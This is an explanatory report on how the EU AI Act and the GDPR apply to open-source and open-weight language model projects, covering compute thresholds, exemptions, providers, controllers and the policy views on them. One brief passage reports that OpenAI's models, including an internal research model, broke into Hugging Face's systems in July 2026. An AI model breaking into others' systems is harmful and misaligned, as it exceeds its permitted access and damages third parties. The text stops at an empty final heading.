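# Data protection and EU AI Act duties for open-source projects building frontier language models

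## The two EU laws and the open projects they reach

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its developers train it on very large collections of documents, most of them from the web. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it produces. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and alter the model.

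Two European Union (EU) laws apply to people who build frontier language models. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, contains a chapter on what it calls general-purpose AI models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects information about people, which web text contains in large amounts. A developer in California or Beijing who puts a model on the EU market has the same AI Act duties as one in Paris, and the GDPR also applies to some data controllers outside the EU. The AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free licence from some duties, but the GDPR has no such exemption.

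### Why the AI Act treats models apart from systems

In the AI Act, a model is the trained network and a system is what somebody builds with it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Most of the Act concerns systems, which it grades by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters; limited-risk uses; and uses with little or no risk.

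Grading by use works badly for a language model, which has many uses. The same weights can rank applicants in one product and write birthday poems in another, and the people who trained them may never hear of either. The company that builds the ranking tool knows how the model will be used, but it cannot meet its own duties without some information about what the model can do and where it fails. That need is the Commission's main reason for placing duties on the model's developer as well. The Act's drafters also worried about what the Act calls systemic risks, which are dangers that come with the most advanced models and spread to every product built on them.

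A company that fills more than one role has the duties of each. If a recruitment firm builds its tool on somebody else's open model, the firm is responsible for the high-risk system and the model's developer is responsible for the model. A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot is responsible for both the model and the chatbot.

### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A university group that trains a model and studies it in-house therefore has no GPAI duties.

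Publication can end that exception. Whoever places a model on the EU market under their own name is its provider, whether or not they charge for it. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository as placing on the market. The Act also refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", a condition that matters for volunteers.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test. A model meets it if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

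A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. One with 70 billion parameters gets there after about 240 billion, a small fraction of what developers now use. For anyone building near the frontier, then, this part of the test is a formality.

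It matters more at the bottom of the range. The Commission changed the value it had proposed in its public consultation. Its reference list had included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those only for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The compute threshold is a proxy, and what a model can actually do may override it. A model that only transcribes speech is not a GPAI model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually capable model below the threshold can be one. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

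### Three levels of duty

A provider's duties depend on whether the model poses systemic risk and, if it does not, on whether the release qualifies as open. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk. The table follows the list of duties in the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines.

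| Duty of the provider | Open model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to those who build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
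| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

In the table, a model is "open" only if its provider releases it under a free and open-source licence, takes no payment in any form for it, and publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage. A developer who posts weights under a more restrictive licence falls into the middle column, even if anyone can download them.

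### When the duties apply

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, offered to work with them informally, especially those that had signed the voluntary Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

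The duties start at different times for two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so the later deadline applies to it. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the duties apply as soon as that model reaches the EU market.

The deadline for updated models is less clear. The Commission treats everything a provider does after one large pre-training run, the stage that builds a model's general abilities, as work on the same model. On that reading, a project that keeps refining a model it published in 2024 would keep the 2027 deadline, but a new pre-training run would create a new model with no grace period.

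The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed part of the AI Act, though not this part. The regulation is one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities meant to oversee those systems were both late, so lawmakers moved the high-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

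The reported delay to the AI Act did not change the dates for GPAI models, so it does not give projects building them more time. Article 113 sets when each part of the Act begins to apply, and Article 111 gives extra time for systems and models already on the market. The amendments to those two articles deal with high-risk systems, the marking of synthetic content, new bans on systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent, and some technical provisions.

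### The GDPR

Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two narrow provisions on correcting bias and on supervised test environments. So a provider can meet every duty in the table above and still breach the GDPR.

That law covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes public information, such as a name and job title on a company's website, or a forum post if a reader could work out who wrote it. It also includes false information, so when a model generates a slander about a real person, the output is personal data about that person. "Processing" covers almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, filtering and publishing them. A developer who scrapes the web for training text is therefore processing personal data as soon as the scraping starts, usually about millions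 of people who have never heard of the project.

Responsibility lies with the controller, meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training chapter for data protection professionals, says that the developer of a language model is likely to be the controller for the personal data in its training set. It acknowledges that the controller can be hard to identify in a collaborative open-source project, but says that the duties still apply.

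A controller needs a legal basis before it processes anything, and Article 6 contains six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interest of the controller or of somebody else

Private developers who scrape the web cannot ask everyone whose data they collect for consent, so they tend to rely on legitimate interest. This legal basis applies only if the processing is necessary for the purpose and people's interests and rights do not outweigh the developer's interest. Data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters needs a further justification under Article 9, and web text contains plenty of each. The controller must also collect no more data than its purpose requires and keep the data accurate.

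People have the right to ask a controller whether it holds data about them and to get a copy. They can also have errors corrected, demand erasure in certain cases, and object to processing based on legitimate interest. The controller normally has a month to answer. It must also tell people that it is using their data, even when it got the data from somewhere else, unless informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. These duties are routine for a customer database, but a language model has no row to look up and delete, and lawyers and engineers still disagree over whether its weights contain personal data.

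The GDPR has no equivalent of the AI Act's open-source exemption, so a model's licence and price make no difference. It relaxes some rules for scientific research, depending on the purpose of the work and the safeguards in place. It also exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption is hard to apply to a publicly released model. The other half of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but as of December 2026 Parliament and Council are still negotiating it and the existing rules apply.

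### Who the open projects are

People use "open" for different kinds of release. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence says and however little its developer reveals about the training. A fully open model also comes with its code and either the training data or the means to rebuild them. "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source,'" the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

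Fully open models come mostly from public bodies, non-profits and volunteers. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, is building models for Europe's languages. Fully open releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla's technology chief does, though, single out a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code.

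The companies Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, in China, publish their models' weights partly for commercial reasons. US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other firms can host the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this in effect makes their hardware part of Moonshot's distribution, while Moonshot can still sell access itself.

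The AI Act's exemption depends on the licence, the absence of payment and the published weights, not on the data. A company that keeps its training set secret can therefore qualify for the same relief as a project that publishes everything. The fully open project may even be worse off under the GDPR, because publishing a training set is a further act of processing that needs its own justification, and because it lets anyone search the text for their own name.

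### How near the frontier open models stand

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on one composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

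Other measures give longer lags. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry found a lag of 6-7 months in cybersecurity, which matters a good deal for systemic risk (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open model in that area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka's count also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier may be greater. All three of these leading open models come from companies, not from public or volunteer projects.

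## Three views of what open projects should owe

A volunteer group with a small research model and a company with a near-frontier one can publish their weights under the same licence. People disagree about how much that licence should affect their duties. Some want lighter duties for open projects because they see openness itself as a safeguard. Others want duties to depend on what a model can do, whatever its licence. Data protection campaigners focus on the people whose data was used for training, and for them neither the licence nor the model's ability changes much.

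### Openness as a reason for lighter duties

The case for lighter duties developed in 2023, when the European Parliament proposed demanding rules for all large general-purpose models. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, replied with an open letter, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). LAION argued that researchers and authorities can audit an open model, find its risks and work on countermeasures. It also argued that smaller firms can build on open models instead of depending on a few large suppliers, and that organisations can adapt them without sending sensitive data to another company.

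Three months later LAION published a longer paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, with Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models), GitHub, Creative Commons, the think tank Open Future and the research group EleutherAI. It gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into flattering illustrations and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model whose training set, LAION-5B, was public and searchable. A reporter could therefore find specific training images that contributed to this. With a closed model, the reporter could have documented the bias but could not have traced it to the training data.

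Research depends on the same access. EleutherAI's Pythia suite has 16 language models, all trained on the same data in the same order, each with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). Scientists can use them to study how models come to reproduce passages of their training text, which also matters for privacy.

But both examples rely on open training data. Weights alone let outsiders test and modify a model, but not see what it was trained on. The safeguard argument is therefore much stronger for Apertus or OLMo than for an open-weight model with unpublished training data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) criticised lawmakers for exempting both kinds of model alike, which gives developers no regulatory incentive to publish their data.

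The other half of the case is that volunteer groups may struggle to comply. Parliament's draft called for a quality management system, which suits developers with a finished product and staff who know the law. It also expected developers to log the resources that training consumed, which only the owner of the computing cluster can measure accurately. Developers would also have had to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. A volunteer group may have nobody to do these tasks, which a large company can give to its legal department. LAION therefore warned that uniform rules would entrench the biggest firms.

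The 2023 coalition wanted the AI Act to follow the EU's approach to ordinary open-source software. The EU's draft laws on cybersecurity and product liability largely exempted people who supplied free software outside a commercial transaction, and placed the duties on the manufacturer that built the software into a product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the AI Act might instead treat upstream projects as if they were selling products.

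Lawmakers have since addressed much of this complaint with the open-source exemption. It leaves two duties in place, and small teams can evidently manage one of them, the training summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model and the one for Apertus, which got top marks. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. These results support the claim that open projects are more transparent, but they make it hard to argue that this duty is too heavy for them. The study did not cover audits or risk assessments, where the argument about cost is more plausible.

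By 2026 the argument had moved to the most capable models and gained much richer backers. On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in calling on policymakers to promote open weights (Fortune, 2026). By August more than 200 organisations had signed their open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed. The letter is about American policy and does not discuss EU law. It followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

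The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This argument supports releasing a dangerous model only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, and the signatories give no evidence on that. Many of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

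### Duties that follow capability

Supporters of open models often compare them with Linux, the open-source operating system. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) used the comparison to argue that a worldwide community finds and fixes flaws faster than any one company. That process works for software because users want the fixes and install them when a maintainer publishes a patch. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a fix, and can keep the old copy or remove the safeguards themselves.

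In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that nobody can recall weights after release, because copies spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed, and well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for that purpose anyway.

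If a licence cannot stop misuse, it arguably should not excuse a developer from checking for misuse. *Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers in which a developer may release a model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows. Models below certain levels of risk would face minimal restrictions. Developers of more capable models would need progressively stronger evidence that they can control the risks. The report also suggests an intermediate option for some frontier models, in which only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as researchers now apply for access to medical databases such as UK Biobank.

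The report's main evidence is that developers are inconsistent in how they decide on releases. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on combined benchmarks, with few constraints. The comparison shows that each company decided for itself whether to release its model, without a common standard or an outside check. It does not establish that R1 was dangerous, because, as the report acknowledges, the benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The think tank fears that the AI Act could make the inconsistency worse if closed models get rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little.

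Recital 104 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, treats openness as a substitute for some of the paperwork. Anyone can inspect a published model, so its provider need not write up the same information for the authorities. But publishing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so providers must still publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. An open licence is not enough to exempt the provider of a model that poses systemic risk from the duties, since being able to inspect a dangerous capability does not remove it.

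The think tank itself acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, which weakens its position. It replies that a developer who waits can still publish later, but one who publishes cannot take the model back. That is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large, but a poor one for holding back a modest model, because waiting also hurts researchers who need the weights and firms that would otherwise depend on a closed supplier. Applying the argument therefore requires a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The think tank proposes that public AI safety institutes lead work on the risk thresholds and test methods, which would at least spare small projects from developing their own.

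### Data rights first

The argument so far has been about developers, users and attackers. It has left out the people whose old forum posts ended up in the training set, usually without their having any say in it.

Campaigners for data rights give priority to the people whose data is used. The best known is Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, an organisation that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits. In noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), Schrems attacked a proposed change to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. He objected that companies' profits would typically outweigh a fundamental right, even for people who had never been their customers and for text written decades ago.

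In March 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, made the legal case against a special ground for AI in its *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi argues that the GDPR should apply to every technology in the same way, that the existing legal grounds are flexible enough, and that a special ground would create a presumption that reusing data on a huge scale is legitimate.

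EDRi also objects to two kinds of special treatment that an open project might hope for:

- **Exemptions for small organisations.** EDRi calls carve-outs by company size incompatible with fundamental rights. It was writing about browser signals that refuse tracking, but the reasoning carries over, since a leaked home address does the same harm whoever leaked it.
- **A broader definition of scientific research.** EDRi fears that companies would relabel commercial AI development to benefit from the GDPR's looser rules for research. A university consortium that publishes its methods is less exposed to this objection than a company is.

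EDRi also argues that the purpose of training cannot be separated from the purpose for which somebody later deploys the system. This is awkward for anyone who publishes weights, because an open project does not choose those later uses and often never learns of them.

Both organisations have large companies in mind, and neither document discusses volunteer projects. But their reasoning does not depend on the developer's size or motives. A free licence gives the model's users permission from its developer. It cannot waive the rights of the people described in the training text, because they are not party to it.

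However, data rights are not absolute, since the legal basis of legitimate interest already involves weighing them against a developer's interests. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted in February 2026 that this basis can in principle cover AI training, though they considered a new article unnecessary. Public benefit can therefore count in an open project's favour, but EDRi and noyb reject a law that settles the balance in advance.

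### Where the views overlap

A volunteer group that trains a seven-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. That is enough for the model to count as GPAI, but only about a fiftieth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. EleutherAI and the Centre for Future Generations would probably both let the group publish with light duties. The 2023 coalition wanted every such model to meet basic requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. It would have reserved heavier duties for models that are deployed commercially or pass a certain threshold.

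Suppose the same group gets enough computing power to train a frontier model. The licence and the volunteers are the same, but the coalition's own proposal would allow heavier duties. One person can therefore consistently want light treatment for the small model and a full safety evaluation for the large one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) describes how open weights allow more research and testing but also make risks harder to manage, because people can modify the weights.

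The jump in size would matter less to noyb and EDRi. The group's duties to the people in its data began when it collected the text, and even a small model may repeat someone's phone number.

Most advocates of openness do not ask to escape those duties. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* tells developers to follow existing privacy and copyright rules and points them to tools for redacting personal data. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". In the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* of November 2025, Mozilla, Hugging Face, LAION, EleutherAI and others asked European leaders to open up more publicly funded, public-domain and other non-sensitive public-sector data for open-source AI while protecting privacy. Their request leaves out the harder case of personal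 data from the open web.

All sides support transparency about training data. Open Future worked with Mozilla on proposals for the official summary template, then judged the result inadequate in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). Blankvoort and colleagues point out that privacy regulators also need this information to assess whether developers trained on sensitive data. There is less agreement on publishing the dataset itself, because doing so would help auditors but also expose the people in it.

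### Where they part

- **Who is responsible?** A community may have hundreds of contributors and no legal entity, but both laws need somebody to hold the duties.
- **What should the licence lift?** Open Future thinks the Act already asks too little about training data, while others in the open-source world would like fewer duties of any kind.
- **Where does systemic risk begin?** EleutherAI and its partners accepted the idea of a threshold but left the AI Office to set it.
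- **Can a developer manage that risk after release?** If not, the only effective safeguards are those in place before publication.
- **Is it lawful to scrape personal data for training?** The answer turns on how much weight an open project's public benefit carries against the rights of people who never agreed to take part.
- **Do the weights themselves hold personal data?** If they do, everyone who downloads the model gets a copy of that data, and erasing it becomes very hard.
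- **Can the authorities enforce any of this?** The developer may be abroad, and thousands of other people may already have the model.

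## Who is responsible when a community builds a model

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider, and the GDPR places them on the controller of the personal data. Both definitions cover individuals and any "other body" as well as companies, so lacking a legal entity does not exempt a volunteer group from either law. It is harder to work out who in the group has the duties, and the answer can differ between the two laws because the provider is whoever releases the model, while the controller is whoever decides what happens to the data.

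### Finding the provider

A provider develops a GPAI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If one company trains a model on behalf of another, which then releases it, the European Commission treats the second company as the provider. A project that uploads its weights to somebody else's repository is still the provider, and hosting the weights does not by itself make the repository's owner one.

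The Commission's guidelines cover community projects in one example. In it, a collaborative or consortium has different people and organisations develop a model for it, then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the collaborative or consortium itself might be. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment but gives no criteria for choosing between the two.

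Treating the coordinator as the provider works well enough for a funded consortium such as OpenEuroLLM, where contracts can say who coordinates. It is harder to apply to a group that organises itself in a chat channel, where three people may share the coordinating or nobody may clearly do it. Treating the whole group as the provider avoids that question, but a group without legal personality may be unable to sign a contract or pay a fine. Since the definition of a provider depends on the name under which a model appears, the obvious evidence would be the name on the model's page and the account that uploaded the weights. A volunteer who uploads a group's model from a personal account therefore risks being treated as its provider, which is one reason for a project to set up a legal entity.

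### When an upload reaches the EU market

Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The Commission's examples include uploads to public repositories, software libraries, cloud services, phone apps and copies installed on a customer's own machines. None of these examples requires a finished model, so a project that posts checkpoints during training may have placed its model on the market months before the final version is ready.

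Volunteers can argue against this because the Act counts only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A free model can evidently be part of a commercial activity, but the condition would be pointless if every free model met it.

Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) draws on two other EU texts to work out what counts as commercial activity. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, defines it as supplying goods in a business-related context. Non-profits can operate in such a context, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what it is and what they intend, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside it. A recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, states that supplying free and open-source software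 is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Hugging Face suggests that the AI Act might follow the same approach, but accepts that the question is open.

The structure of the AI Act counts against a broad version of this argument. Its open-source exemption covers only models that nobody monetises, and it leaves two duties in place. If unmonetised releases were never commercial, those two duties would apply to hardly any open model. They would still apply to some, because a company such as DeepSeek can give a model away to promote the rest of its business, so a narrower version is plausible. It is strongest for a single release by hobbyists without a sponsor, and much weaker for a non-profit that regularly publishes models for companies to build into products.

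A project cannot avoid the AI Act by publishing from outside the EU, since people in the EU can download from most public repositories. A developer may also be responsible when another company brings its model to the EU. Suppose a developer in Singapore gives its weights to a local company, which builds a chatbot and launches it in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the launch, with the Singapore developer as its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other people's products. The chatbot company then becomes the provider. An open project that did this would probably lose the open-source exemption, because its licence would no longer let everyone use the model freely.

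### Research before and after release

Article 2(8), one of two research exclusions in the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A project heading for systemic-risk scale cannot rely on this exclusion completely because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it.

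Article 2(6), which has no such cut-off, excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Hugging Face reads this generously, as covering any model whose developer primarily aims to release it as a scientific artefact, particularly in academic and non-profit settings.

The exclusion requires scientific research to be a model's sole purpose, so a model built primarily for research may not qualify. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exclusion covers only models developed for scientific research and used for nothing else. It cites an earlier paper by Hacker and colleagues, who thought that public release probably ends the exclusion. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer credibly say that research is its only purpose.

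Pistillo also draws a comparison with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH relaxes some of its rules for scientific research on less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and treats research aimed at developing products separately. By analogy, a laboratory that gives its weights to a few vetted academics might still be doing scientific research, while a project that publishes them openly would not. A court need not accept the analogy. The GDPR's recitals describe scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and other scholars have used them for guidance.

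Relief for scientific research is also hard to combine with the open-source exemption, so a university has to choose which one it wants to be able to argue for. A research-only licence makes it easier to argue that a model serves only science, but it disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that also allows other uses.

Recital 109 appears to exempt people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, though they should be encouraged to comply. However, Pistillo points out that under the Court of Justice's case law, a recital cannot override a law's articles. Article 2 exempts individuals who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity, but it has no equivalent exemption for individuals who develop models.

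Closed developers are debating a different question, about models they never release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes up this question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI later reported that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

The case for excluding such models rests on the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems when someone places them on the market or puts them into service, including for their own use. For GPAI models, Article 2 refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo replies that companies can do little with a model until they build it into a system with tools and access to data, and that under Recital 97 a provider that puts such a system into service has also placed the model on the market. The European Commission takes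 a middle position, counting internal use if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A university that used an unpublished language model to sort student applications would probably be covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only helps a company's engineers train its successor.

An open project cannot rely on these arguments once it has published its model. Publishing a modest model can therefore create duties that keeping a far more capable model in-house arguably does not.

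### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

Most people who modify an open model never become providers. Under the Commission's test, they do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indication of such a change. The test applies to people outside the project, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who fine-tunes a model on the project's behalf, which continues the project's own work.

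Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A group that fine-tunes the model on two billion tokens of conversation uses about 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2,500 times too little to matter. To reach the threshold, it would need to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

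The calculation changes if the original developer has not disclosed its training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| GPAI model without systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic-risk model | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the first figure corresponds to only about 80 billion tokens. Suppose a Finnish group trains the model on 100 billion tokens of Finnish text, which takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the group knows how the original was trained, its compute is a fiftieth of the threshold. If it doesn't know and can't work it out, it has crossed the fallback threshold and is presumed to be a provider. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the number of training tokens may be secret,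 so community groups are safer building on fully open models.

Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to document the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

Compute is a poor measure of some changes. People can remove a model's safeguards with very little training, and this may change the risk it poses much more than training it on a hundred billion tokens of Finnish text would. The European Commission's underlying test could cover such a modification, because it mentions systemic risk and the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. But the Commission also tells modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers specifically when they pass one third, so someone below that level has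 good grounds for thinking the duties do not apply.

### The representative in the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before releasing a GPAI model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documentation available for ten years after release, and answers requests from the AI Office. The authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Anyone considering the role is therefore likely to want to examine the project first, and will probably charge a fee.

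Open-source projects based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there if they meet the conditions of the open-source exemption and their model poses no systemic risk. This is useful for Apertus, which is developed in Switzerland. Its team would need a representative if it trained a model with systemic risk, no matter how open the licence.

Article 27 of the GDPR separately requires controllers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The exception for occasional, low-risk processing that does not involve sensitive data on a large scale is hard to claim for a web scrape. An open licence does not exempt a project from this duty.

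### Controllers and joint controllers

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends more on who makes the decisions about the data than on whose name is on the model. These decisions include which sites to scrape, what to filter out, how long to keep the raw text and whether to publish it. If several people or bodies make these decisions together, they are joint controllers.

Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree openly on who does what, particularly on who informs people and who answers their requests. They must make the essence of that agreement available to the people concerned. Whatever the agreement says, those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. For example, if a group has agreed that its data team handles erasure requests, someone can still send one to the university that helped design the dataset.

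Three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union show how easily joint control arises:

- In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), members of the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken notes about people they visited while preaching from door to door. The Court held that the religious community was a joint controller with its members, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. It did not matter whether the community had seen the notes or given written instructions.
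- *Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.
- In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian health app, the Court held that organisations can be joint controllers without any formal agreement between them.

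The Finnish case is the closest to a community project because the members were volunteers who worked separately and decided for themselves what to write down. A group that encourages hundreds of people to collect text should expect a court to hold it responsible for the collecting, even if none of its organisers looks at the files. Under the second case, a participant is responsible only for the stages it helps to decide.

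The household exemption is unlikely to protect volunteers who contribute to a public model. It covers individuals who process data in a purely personal or household activity, such as keeping an address book. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a Swedish church volunteer had written about colleagues on her home page. The Court held that the exemption did not cover publication on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The Finnish preachers could not rely on it either. Someone who experiments with a small dataset at home may be exempt.

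People who only write code are in a better position. Someone who publishes a general web-scraping tool but has no say in what others collect with it does not decide the purpose or means of any particular scrape. The GDPR's recitals encourage software makers to design with data protection in mind, but the legal duties fall on whoever uses the software on personal data. The position changes when a programmer also runs the project's scraper or chooses which sites it visits, because these are decisions about data, even when made through a line in a configuration file.

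### One project under both laws

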